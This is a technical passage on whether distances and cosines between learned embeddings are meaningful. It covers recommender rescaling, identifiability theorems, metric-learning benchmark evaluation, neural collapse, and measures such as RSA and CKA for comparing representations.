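The best-known example comes from recommender systems. A typical recommender gives each user and each item a vector and predicts the user's interest in the item from their dot product. People then use the cosine between two item vectors to measure how similar the items are, although training never used that cosine. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that these cosines can be arbitrary.

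Suppose two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. A user at (2, 3) gets dot-product scores of 5 and −1. Multiply every item's first coordinate by 10 and divide every user's first coordinate by 10. The items become (10, 1) and (10, −1), the user becomes (0.2, 3), and the scores are still 5 and −1. But the cosine between the items is now 99/101, or about 0.98. Rescaling the second coordinate in the same way instead would make it about −0.98.

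Whether training rules this out depends on the regulariser, the penalty that keeps the learned numbers small. Let X be the table of which users consumed which items, with the user vectors as the rows of XA and the item vectors as the rows of B. Steck and colleagues compare two common objectives:

$$\|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda\,\|AB^\top\|^2$$

$$\|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda\left(\|XA\|^2 + \|B\|^2\right)$$

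The first depends on A and B only through their product, and the stretch doesn't change that product. If the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one permitted stretch makes the cosine between every two different items exactly 0. Another permitted stretch gives completely different similarities but the same predictions.

The second objective penalises users and items separately, so stretching changes the penalty. In the example, the first coordinates contribute 2² = 4 from the user and 1² + 1² = 2 from the items, for a total of 6. Stretching by 10 changes these contributions to 0.04 and 200. The total is lowest, at 5.66, for a stretch of about 1.19, so the objective fixes one scale for each coordinate.

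Even when training fixes the distances, they can be poor measures of similarity. Under the second objective, the item vectors weight each direction of variation in the data by $\sqrt{\sigma - \lambda}$, where σ is that direction's singular value (its strength in the data). If two items' shared variation has σ = 10 and their opposed variation has σ = 2, their cosine is 8/(12 − 2λ), which is 0.67 for λ near 0, 0.8 for λ = 1 and 0.98 for λ = 1.9. Engineers usually choose λ to improve predictions, so the reported similarity is partly a side effect of that choice. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the second objective gives the best similarities.

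They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and learned vectors with 50 coordinates. Three moderate choices of stretch under the first objective gave visibly different patterns of item similarity, and the second objective gave another. They present these results only as heat maps, so the simulation shows how much the cosines vary but doesn't measure how well each version recovers the clusters.

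When gradient descent takes small steps and the loss depends only on $AB^\top$, the matrix $A^\top A - B^\top B$ keeps its initial value throughout training. The starting weights therefore set the scale and limit which of the equally good solutions training can reach. Two runs with similarly small starting weights may well agree, but that agreement comes from the training setup and isn't evidence about the items.

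### Training on the cosine itself

The obvious fix is to train on the similarity measure people will later use. Stretching a coordinate usually changes a loss built from cosines, such as the version of InfoNCE in the text-embedding recipe described earlier. Scaling every vector to length 1 during training has the same effect, because the dot product is then the cosine. Scaling the vectors after training doesn't help, because the two stretched items still have a cosine of 0.98.

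One remaining freedom, to rotate or reflect all the vectors together, is harmless because doing so changes their coordinates but no distance or cosine. For example, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, compared two sets of axes for the same word vectors. "Ultraviolet" and "light" had a cosine of 0.485 on both, although only one set had axes with recognisable meanings.

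Pairs that the loss never compares are a bigger concern. Suppose training compares queries with documents, and two documents are each at 45 degrees to a query. Rotating one document around the query leaves both cosines with the query at 0.71, while the cosine between the documents varies from 1 to 0. Queries in other directions restrict this movement, so the variety of the training queries matters. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) credit Zimmermann and colleagues with a theorem for InfoNCE. Under this theorem, training fixes the vectors up to rotation, reflection and shift if matching examples vary equally in all directions of the hidden factors behind the data. Nobody can check that condition without knowing the factors.

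Steck and colleagues also suggest comparing users outside the embedding space, by taking cosines between the rows of $XAB^\top$. Each row contains one user's predicted interest in every item, and stretching does not change these cosines.

### Do equal outputs mean equal distances?

Language models have the same freedom in their last layer. They score each possible next word by the dot product of a context vector and a word vector. Multiplying the context vectors by any invertible matrix, and the word vectors by the transpose of its inverse, leaves every score unchanged. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) sets out the known theorem that if two models give identical probabilities and their vectors span the whole space, the vectors can differ in essentially only this way. The matrix could be the stretch by 10 above,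 so even identical outputs don't fix cosines.

Training can constrain the distances in hidden layers even less. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every solution for networks with two linear layers. Without further penalties, almost any pattern of similarity among the hidden vectors is compatible with the same outputs. In a task that placed items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant.

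Penalising the hidden vectors and the output weights separately, as in Steck and colleagues' second objective, made the similarities unique, and they followed the hierarchy. Penalising the weights of both layers also made the similarities unique, but they reflected both the hierarchy and similarities among the inputs. A researcher comparing these two networks could conclude that only one had learned the taxonomy, even though both gave the same answers on the training data.

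Two real models never have exactly equal outputs. Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly equal outputs are not enough if closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between probability distributions. They started with a classifier whose vectors form one cluster per label, then constructed a second with the clusters arranged differently and each label's output vector moved with its cluster. As the output vectors get longer, both classifiers give nearly all the probability to the same label, so their outputs converge while the clusters don't move. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one set of vectors is a linear transformation of the other, never rose above 0.001.

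They saw something similar in image classifiers with two-dimensional vectors. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run and between automobiles and horses in another. The two models performed about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between them was above 1.1, so their outputs were not close. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes.

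The follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that if two models have nearly the same logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, then their last-layer vectors must be close to linear transformations of each other. A small KL divergence also guarantees this in principle, but the bound on the squared logit gap multiplies the divergence by $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$, where τ is no larger than any probability that either model assigns. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, τ is at most 1/50,000 and the factor is at least 23 million.

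The difference showed up in student networks trained to imitate a teacher. On a synthetic task, every student reached 99.9% accuracy, but those that matched the teacher's probabilities had a mean canonical correlation with it of 0.58, compared with 0.999 for those that matched its logits. On bird images, a linear classifier using the probability-matching students' vectors predicted attributes such as crest colour only slightly better than chance. Even a correlation of 0.999 doesn't show that cosines agree, because stretching the vectors along one direction can change their cosines without changing this score.

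Ordinary retraining seems to change distances less drastically. Nelson and colleagues compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. After the best rotation, shift and overall rescaling, the average distance between matching vectors was still 15% of the diameter of the whole cloud of vectors. Allowing any linear transformation lowered this only to 13%. For two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, the figures were 21% and 18%. Uneven stretching therefore explains little of the difference between training runs that use the same recipe. Errors of this size could still easily change which items are nearest neighbours.

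### Measure the path after decoding

For generative models, there is a geometric way round the problem. These models have a decoder f, which turns a latent vector z into an output such as an image. Take a path γ between two latent vectors, decode many points along it, and add up the distances between successive outputs. As the steps shrink, the sum becomes the integral that Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2022), in *Pulling back information geometry*, write as

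$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\gamma(t)^\top J^\top J\,\dot\gamma(t)}\;dt$$

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at γ(t). The matrix $J^\top J$ is the pullback metric. It does the job of M in the Mahalanobis distance, except that it can change from place to place. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest such path.

Suppose a decoder sends the number z to the point (cos z, sin z) on a circle, for z between 1 and 3. A second model stores w = z² instead, and its decoder takes the square root first. Both can produce the same outputs. The outputs for z = 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced in the first latent space, but the second puts them at 1, 4 and 9, with gaps of 3 and 5. Along the decoded arc, both gaps are 1 in both models.

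Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, proved that this works in general. Suppose two models generate the same distribution of data, their smooth decoders cover the same surface, and neither decoder sends two latent points to the same output. Each latent point in one model then has exactly one partner in the other that decodes to the same output. A path and its partner path decode to the same curve, so they have the same length. The shortest path between two points is therefore as long as the shortest path between their partners. Syrota and colleagues also showed that straight-line latent distances are identifiable only if the decoded surface is flat.

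To test this, they trained 30 models from different random seeds and measured distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For every pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across models by its mean. Geodesic distances varied less than straight-line ones, with t-statistics of −8.64 on handwritten digits and −22.33 on photographs of faces. The face model's decoder didn't have to satisfy the one-to-one condition, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on meeting the theory's assumptions exactly. Part of the benefit may come from averaging, though, since they computed the geodesics with an ensemble of eight decoders.

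Every geodesic needs its own iterative optimisation, so a full table of distances takes a lot of computation. If the decoder is noisy, the length of a path is also random. One can average the metric first or average the lengths, and the two methods give different answers. *Identifying latent distances with Finslerian geometry* (Pouplin, Eklund and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a class of smooth random decoders, the relative difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of output dimensions, so averaging the metric, which is simpler, is usually adequate.

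The bigger problem is that someone has to choose the distance between outputs. Raw pixel distance would put the shifted 4s from Hadsell and colleagues' experiment far from the originals, even if the user only cares which digit each image shows. For decoders that output probabilities, Arvanitidis and colleagues offer the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures small steps by how much they change the distribution. For a yes-or-no outcome, moving from 50% to 90% is 4.4 times as far as moving from 90% to 99% in ordinary distance, but only 2.1 times as far under Fisher–Rao. Either choice makes the geodesic distance identifiable, but the distance claim can be true for at most one of them. Text-embedding models usually have no decoder, so using the method on them would require building one.

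### Retrain and compare

Before retraining anything, it's worth writing down the loss and looking for a change to the vectors that doesn't affect it, such as a stretch with a compensating change elsewhere. If that change alters the distances, training doesn't fix them.

The empirical test is to retrain with new random seeds and compute the distances among the same items each time. Syrota and colleagues used 30 seeds, but even five would expose a badly unstable distance. It also helps to vary choices that shouldn't affect the meaning, such as the regularisation strength, because runs of an identical recipe can share an arbitrary scale. Here are invented distances for the four concepts from two runs, both rescaled to have the same mean:

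| Pair | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| animal–dog | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| animal–eagle | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| animal–salmon | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| dog–eagle | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| eagle–salmon | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| dog–salmon | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The two runs agree on the nearest neighbour of three of the four items. *Animal* is nearest to *dog*, *eagle* and *salmon* in both runs, but the nearest neighbour of *animal* changes from *dog* in Run 1 to *salmon* in Run 2. Of the 15 comparisons between two pairs, 10 come out the same way, including all nine between a one-step pair and a two-step pair. Individual distances change by up to 20%. These runs support the claim that each animal is closer to *animal* than to the other animals. From Run 1 alone, someone might also conclude that the model treats dogs as more typical animals than salmon, but Run 2 gives the opposite result.

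With more items, the same report would give the spread of each distance across runs, the rank correlation between runs, and the average overlap of the neighbour lists. Rare and common words need separate figures, since earlier work cited in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found neighbours less reliable for rare words. If retraining the whole model is too expensive, one can repeat only the final embedding stage, but this misses any variation from the earlier stages.

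Distances that agree across runs can still be wrong. Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical identifiability, which is agreement between runs, from structural identifiability, which is recovery of the real factors behind the data. A bias from the training data would probably recur under every seed. Zhou and colleagues found a likely example in BERT, an early language model. The more common a word was in the training text, the lower the cosine similarity between two of its uses, even when people judged the meaning to be the same.

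They classified pairs as having the same meaning using a cosine cut-off of 0.8, tuned on training examples. For the most frequent tenth of the examples, people judged 54% of pairs to have the same meaning, while the cut-off accepted only 25%. The effect remained after they controlled for the number of dictionary senses. The vectors for different uses of a word also spread over a larger region when the word was more common, with a correlation of 0.62 between log frequency and the radius of the smallest ball containing ten of the word's vectors. A simple correction, adding frequency to a model that predicted human ratings from cosine, raised the variance explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

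BERT's original training didn't use cosines between word vectors, but current text-embedding models are commonly trained on cosines between whole texts, so the effect may be a different size in them. The check is easy to repeat on a new model by taking pairs that people rate as equally similar, sorting them by word frequency, and seeing whether the cosine changes with frequency.

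## Test the learned distance on items and relations it was not trained on

Distances that stay nearly the same when a network is retrained may still be right only for the items in the training data. A network trained on photographs of a hundred bird species can memorise which of them belong together. Researchers have to measure its distances on species outside the training data to find out whether they hold more widely.

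### Held-out classes

Metric-learning researchers usually test a learned distance on unseen items by dividing a dataset by class. Their three standard image collections are CUB200 (11,788 photographs of 200 bird species), Cars196 (16,185 photographs of 196 car models) and Stanford Online Products, or SOP (120,053 photographs of 22,634 products). They train the network on the first half of the classes. They then use each photograph from the other half as a query and rank the remaining test photographs by their distance from it.

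Recall@K is the share of queries with at least one photograph of the right class among the K nearest. Recall@1 depends only on the single nearest neighbour, so it can be perfect even when the classes are scattered. Suppose four dog photographs lie on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and four wolf photographs at 5, 6, 15 and 16. Each photograph has one of its own species at distance 1 and all the others at least 4 away, so Recall@1 is 100%. But the next two neighbours of every photograph belong to the other species.

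Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, recommended a stricter score, mean average precision at R, or MAP@R. If R other test photographs share the query's class, the score for that query is

$$\text{MAP@R} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i)$$

where P(i) is the share of correct results among the first i if the i-th result is correct, and 0 if it isn't. In the example R is 3 and only the first result is correct, so every query scores (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or 33%. The position of the correct results matters too. With R = 10, correct results in first and second place give 20%, while correct results in first and tenth place give 12%.

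Many papers also cluster the test vectors and report normalised mutual information (NMI), which measures how well the clusters match the classes. Musgrave and colleagues showed that NMI tends to be high when there are many classes. Networks with random weights scored 73 to 81 out of 100 on SOP, but less than 24 on the other two collections.

### The metric learning reality check

By 2020, published accuracy had been rising for years, and papers often reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues found that much of this rise came from unfair comparisons. One widely cited 2017 paper used a ResNet50 network but compared its results with those of methods that used GoogleNet. With only general pretraining on ImageNet photos and no metric learning, ResNet50 already has a Recall@1 of 48.7% on CUB200, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. *Unbiased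 Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju, 2019) had listed similar mismatches, including vectors with 64 coordinates in some papers and 512 in others.

The older methods also had weak implementations. Many papers copied low scores for the contrastive and triplet losses, some of which seem to come from a 2016 implementation. That implementation used only a small fraction of the available pairs and triplets, and set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most papers also had no validation set. Researchers chose their settings, and often when to stop training, by accuracy on the test classes, which made the test scores too optimistic.

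Musgrave and colleagues then compared 14 methods with the same network, batch size and image processing. They tuned each method on the training classes alone, using cross-validation in which the validation classes never overlapped with the classes used for fitting, and averaged ten runs. These are their results for 512-coordinate vectors, in percent:

| Dataset and score | Pretraining only | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of the 14 |
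|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200, Recall@1 | 51.1 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| CUB200, MAP@R | 14.2 | 26.5 | 26.7 |
| Cars196, Recall@1 | 46.9 | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| Cars196, MAP@R | 5.9 | 24.9 | 28.1 |
| SOP, Recall@1 | 50.7 | 73.1 | 76.2 |
| SOP, MAP@R | 23.4 | 44.4 | 47.4 |

On CUB200, the 2006 loss had the highest Recall@1. The gains of about three points on the other two collections are well outside the confidence intervals, so there was some progress, but far less than a doubling. The table also shows the limits of Recall@1, which considers only the nearest photograph. On Cars196, that photograph was usually of the right car model, but MAP@R never passed 28.1%, so most of the other photographs of that model were missing from the top R or ranked low among them. Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) independently found in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*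 that methods perform much more alike under equal conditions than the literature suggested.

Later gains came largely from better pretrained networks. In *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning*, Patel, Tolias and Matas (2024) combined a new loss and very large batches with networks pretrained on huge image collections. They reached a Recall@1 of 97.2% on Cars196 and 90.8% on SOP, and described such benchmarks as nearly solved. They tuned their settings on a held-out half of the training classes, but reported that this was still not standard practice. *CouCE* (2026) uses the same three collections but emphasizes MAP@R.

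Pretraining at this scale weakens the test. The collections that Patel and colleagues tried included 3.6 billion Instagram images and 2 billion captioned images from the web, which probably contain many of the "unseen" car models. A high score shows that the distance works for these cars, but it's weaker evidence about kinds of object the network has never seen. Products released after the pretraining data was collected would make a better test.

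### Recall falls as classes are added

Recall@K also depends on how many classes are in the test set. Suppose each wrong class independently has a 1% chance of containing something closer to the query than the nearest correct item. With 10 classes, Recall@1 is 0.99⁹, or 91%. With 100 classes, it is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%, although the embedding is no worse. So Patel and colleagues' 97.2% on Cars196, which has 98 test classes, can't be compared directly with their 90.8% on SOP, which has 11,316 test classes.

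As a fix, *Catching Image Retrieval Generalization* (Zhdanov and Karpukhin, 2023) proposes Grouped Recall@K, which divides the classes into equal groups, computes Recall@K within each group and averages the results. For one network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, test Recall@1 was 41.1% without grouping and 66.0% with groups of ten classes. The grouped score is useful for comparing datasets, or the training and test sets of one dataset. But it overestimates how well a search engine would perform, because a group of ten classes usually leaves out most of the images from other classes that resemble the query.

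### Why labels say nothing about dog, wolf and truck

Like the triplet loss, all these scores use labels that record only whether two items belong to the same class. They can show that items of one class lie together, but not whether dogs should be closer to wolves than to trucks, so they can't support claims about how classes are ordered or how far apart they are.

Neural collapse is the extreme case. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers well after they stopped making errors on the training images. Across seven datasets and three types of network, the last-layer vectors of each class converged towards a single point, and the class centres moved towards equal spacing.

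To see what equal spacing means for K classes, measure the class centres from their overall mean and scale them to length 1. If the centres $m_1, \dots, m_K$ were equally far from the mean, they still sum to zero after scaling. If every pair also has the same cosine c, then

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_i m_i\Big\|^2 = K + K(K-1)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With ten classes, the cosine between any two class centres is −1/9 and the distance between them is 1.49. If *dog*, *wolf* and *truck* are among the ten, dogs are exactly as far from wolves as from trucks. Recall@1 and MAP@R are both 100%, because every photograph has the same embedding as the others in its class.

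### How far real networks collapse

Ordinary training gets close to this state with few classes but not with many. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the effective rank of the class centres, which is K − 1 for K equally spaced classes. With the standard classification loss, it was 8.6 out of 9 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but only 57.1 out of 99 on CIFAR-100. Two losses they designed to encourage collapse reached 99.0 on CIFAR-100. The distances between ten well-trained classes therefore vary too little to reflect much about meaning. With a hundred classes they vary more, but uneven spacing alone doesn't show that the distances follow meaning.

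*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) cites a limit of d + 1 equally spaced points in d dimensions. Language models' vocabularies usually far exceed this limit, so the models can't reach perfect equal spacing if every possible next word is a class.

Some finer structure survives inside collapsed classes. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five merged labels. The vectors collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster still contained two smaller ones. They found these smaller clusters without using the original labels, trained a simple classifier on them, and identified the ten original classes in new images with 93% accuracy. This is good evidence that the network kept the distinction between airplanes and dogs at a small scale. The task was fairly easy,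 though, since airplanes and dogs look very different and the researchers knew to look for two groups in each cluster. The result also concerns only differences within a merged label, so it doesn't show that the distances between labels mean anything.

Meaningful distances between labels may appear early in training and then fade. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small language models on artificial languages. In the simplest one, each input contained a shade of red or blue and a variant of one of four shapes, and the model had to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Nothing in the labels indicated that a red circle was more like a red square than like a blue star. Early in training, the similarities between vectors still followed the number of shared attributes, with a correlation close to 1 for some models. By the end of training,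 the vectors had moved towards equal spacing.

The largest models showed both stages most clearly, and the shared attributes could remain visible in earlier layers. An order claim can therefore hold for one checkpoint or layer but not another in the same model. Zhao and colleagues caution that the later stage may not occur in large language models, which usually see most of their data only once, because the models they studied saw the same data many times.

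Training that discards features irrelevant to its labels can also hurt performance on new classes. Roth and colleagues found that Recall@1 on held-out classes was lower when the training vectors varied mainly along a few directions, with correlations stronger than −0.63. To counter this, they sometimes swapped the similar and dissimilar items during training, which pushes members of a class apart. With the contrastive loss, this raised Recall@1 on Cars196 from 75.8% to 81.1%. Spacing classes equally doesn't seem to cause the problem, since it uses as many directions as possible. One of Koromilas and colleagues' losses in fact raised average accuracy on eight other image tasks from 67.0% to 70.7%.

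### Hold out comparisons, then hold out items

A direct test of an order claim uses comparisons of the form "A is closer to B than to C", with answers from a taxonomy or from people. A hundred items give 161,700 sets of three. Each set gives three comparisons, one for each choice of A, for a total of 485,100.

The simplest split holds out some comparisons at random, but this makes the test too easy. Suppose the training data include "dog is closer to wolf than to eagle" and "dog is closer to eagle than to salmon". The held-out comparison "dog is closer to wolf than to salmon" follows from those two, so a model can get it right without learning anything new about the animals.

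It is therefore better to hold out items as well. If 20 of the 100 items never appear in training, 246,480 comparisons involve only familiar items and remain for training, 3,420 involve only new items, and 235,200 mix the two. Researchers should report accuracy separately for familiar, mixed and new comparisons. A model that does well only on familiar comparisons has learned where particular items belong, but not how to place others. This split requires a model that computes vectors from an item's content. If the model instead learns a separate vector for each item, a new item has no vector to test.

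A test can also hold out whole relations. A network could be trained on labels for bird species and then tested on comparisons between families, such as whether one sparrow species is closer to another sparrow species than to a gull. For the full order claim, some test comparisons should also involve four different items, such as whether *dog* and *wolf* are closer to each other than *eagle* and *salmon* are.

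### How many comparisons are needed

A small share of the possible comparisons can be enough to determine an embedding. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019), a guide for experimenters, suggests starting with between dn log n and 2dn log n comparisons for n items in d dimensions. For 100 items in five dimensions, that is about 2,300 (5 × 100 × 4.6) to 4,600 comparisons, at most 1% of the 485,100 possible.

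Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning*, worked out how the number must grow if a model is to predict most new comparisons correctly. The answer is of order min(nd, n²), and the same holds for cosine similarity and for comparisons between four items. An embedding has nd coordinates, and each comparison depends on the sign of a quadratic polynomial in those coordinates:

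$$\|x_A - x_C\|^2 - \|x_A - x_B\|^2 > 0$$

A list of m comparisons has 2^m possible sets of answers. Each answer is the sign of a polynomial in the nd coordinates of an embedding of n items in d dimensions. Once m is a large enough multiple of nd, these polynomials can't produce every combination of signs, so a perfect fit starts to be evidence for the distances. Below that point, an embedding can fit some lists perfectly whatever the answers are, even if they are random. For 1,000 items in 768 dimensions, nd is 768,000, so a perfect fit to a few thousand training comparisons may be no evidence for the distances.

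Far fewer comparisons are enough if the distances are clearly different. Suppose C must be at least 1 + α times as far from A as B is. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin*, proved that for α below 1, the number of comparisons needed for n items is of order n/α², whatever the dimension. For 1,000 items, n/α² is 100,000 when α is 0.1 and 4,000 when α is 0.5, although the theorem leaves out a constant factor.

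The proof projects the items onto a random line. If an embedding satisfies every comparison with margin α, some projection gets slightly more than half of them right, with an excess proportional to α. But if there are many more than n/α² comparisons and their answers are random, no arrangement on a line can exceed one half by that much. So no embedding, in any number of dimensions, can fit those random answers with margin α.

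These theorems are about new comparisons among the same n items, drawn in the same way as the training comparisons. They give no guarantee for new items, which is another reason to test those separately.

### Rank correlation and stress

The share of correct comparisons converts easily to a rank correlation, the natural score for a claim about order. Each comparison is between two pairs of items with different intended distances. The score is the number of comparisons in which the learned distances are in the right order, minus the number in which they are in the wrong order, divided by the total number of comparisons. This version of Kendall's rank correlation is 1 if every comparison is right and −1 if every comparison is wrong.

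A distance claim needs a score that also depends on the sizes of the distances. The usual choice is stress, which compares each learned distance d with the intended distance δ after rescaling:

$$\text{stress} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j} (d_{ij} - s\,\delta_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}}, \qquad s = \frac{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}\,\delta_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} \delta_{ij}^2}$$

Zero means the distances are exactly right up to scale. For a held-out test, s should come from the training pairs, so the test pairs can't influence it.

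The taxonomy of *animal*, *dog*, *salmon* and *eagle* has three one-step pairs and three two-step pairs, which gives nine comparisons between a one-step pair and a two-step pair. The first two rows below use the learned distances from the first table of these concepts. In all four rows, s is fitted to all six pairs.

| Distances | Comparisons right | Rank correlation | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nava and Wyart's fitted curve | 9 of 9 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
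| Invented distances | 8 of 9 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| All six distances equal | 0 of 9 (all tied) | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Best possible in Euclidean space | 9 of 9 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The fitted curve has the better rank correlation, but the invented distances have the lower stress, so the choice between them depends on the claim. In the last two rows, equal distances, which carry no information about the taxonomy, have a stress of 0.32, while the geometry allows a stress of 0.06. The fitted curve's stress of 0.25 is much closer to 0.32 than to 0.06.

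Some papers instead report the stress from non-metric multidimensional scaling, which Arias-Castro treats as another name for ordinal embedding. This version first replaces the intended distances with the best-fitting values that keep the same order. The fitted curve then has zero stress, because 1.67 and 1.90 are in the right order. A low non-metric stress therefore supports a claim about the order of the distances but not about their sizes.

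## Choose a measure for comparing two representations

Stress and rank correlation compare a learned distance with distances that someone wrote down beforehand. Much of the evidence about models' concepts comes instead from comparing two representations, such as those of two language models, two training runs, or a model and a brain. Researchers can't compare these coordinate by coordinate, because coordinate 12 of one model has no special relation to coordinate 12 of another, and the two models may not even have the same number of coordinates. They therefore use summary scores, and a 2023 survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists more than thirty.

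The scores differ mainly in their invariances, which are the changes to a representation that don't affect the score. A score can't be evidence about a property if it is unaffected by a change that alters that property. For example, stretching a coordinate changes the cosines between vectors, so a score that is unaffected by stretching can't show that two models have the same cosines.

### The formulas

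Let X and Y be the two tables of vectors for the same n inputs, where row i of each table is the vector for input i. Subtract each column's mean from that column, so that shifting all the vectors in a table by the same amount doesn't affect the comparison.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts with the distance between every pair of inputs in X and the distance between every pair in Y. It then correlates the two lists:

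$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \operatorname{corr}\left(\{d^X_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{d^Y_{ij}\}_{i<j}\right)$$

As *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out, the name "RSA" doesn't specify which distance or correlation is used. Some papers use Pearson correlation, which depends on the sizes of the distances. Others, such as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), use Spearman correlation, which depends only on their ranks. RSA needs only two lists of distances, not vectors, so one list can come from a taxonomy or from human ratings.

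Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products instead of distances. Linear CKA is the cosine between the tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, with each table treated as one long vector:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Kernel CKA replaces the inner product with another similarity measure, usually $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, where the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It subtracts the row and column means from each table before taking the cosine.

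Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as columns in the narrower table. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares.

Linear regression predicts every column of X from all the columns of Y and reports the share of variance explained:

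$$R^2 = 1 - \min_B \frac{\|X - YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

Predicting Y from X can give a different score than predicting X from Y. If Y is a copy of X with some columns missing, X predicts Y perfectly, but Y may not predict the missing columns.

A Procrustes comparison may rotate or reflect Y to fit X, but may not stretch it. With both tables scaled to the same overall size, the similarity is

$$\max_R \frac{\langle X, YR\rangle}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

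where R is any rotation or reflection and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. If one table has fewer columns, columns of zeros make up the difference.

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap between neighbour lists. If $S_k^X(i)$ is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in X, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{|S_k^X(i) \cap S_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

### One pair of representations, scores from −0.38 to 1

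Suppose two models each give four things a vector with two coordinates. The first coordinate separates animals from vehicles, and the second separates large things from small ones. Model X spreads things out mostly by kind, and model Y mostly by size:

| Item | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| elephant | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| mouse | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| truck | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| scooter | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) |

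CCA and regression both give 1. Dividing X's first column by 3 and multiplying its second by 3 produces Y exactly, and that kind of stretching affects neither score.

The singular values of $X^\top Y$ are 12 and 12, and each table has a squared size of 40, so Procrustes similarity is (12 + 12)/40 = 0.6. The best choice is not to turn Y. Both sets of points form a 6-by-2 rectangle, and a quarter turn would make the outlines coincide, but it would put every item at the wrong corner, with Y's elephant on top of X's mouse.

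The entries of $X^\top X$ are 36 for kind and 4 for size, while those of $Y^\top Y$ are 4 and 36, so linear CKA is (144 + 144)/1312 ≈ 0.22. Rotation and overall scale don't affect CKA, but it gives most weight to the directions of greatest variation, which differ between the two models.

RSA with Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation gives −0.38. The elephant is 2 units from the mouse and 6 from the truck in X, but 6 from the mouse and 2 from the truck in Y. It is 6.3 units from the scooter in both models. RSA on the same distances gives +0.5 with Spearman correlation, because the two longest distances are between the same items in both models and ranking exaggerates the small gap between 6 and 6.3.

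With k = 1, the neighbour score is 0 because each of the four items has a different nearest neighbour in X than in Y. The elephant's, for example, is the mouse in X and the truck in Y. With k = 2, the score is 1 because each item has the same two nearest neighbours in X and Y, which for the elephant are the mouse and the truck.

Kernel CKA depends on the bandwidth, σ. It is 0.23, close to the linear CKA value, when σ is 0.8 times the median distance, 0.38 at 0.4 times, and 0.91 at 0.2 times. With a narrow bandwidth, each item is similar only to itself in both models, so the two similarity tables look alike however the items are arranged.

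| Measure | Ignores rotation? | Ignores overall scale? | Ignores any invertible linear map? | Score here | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
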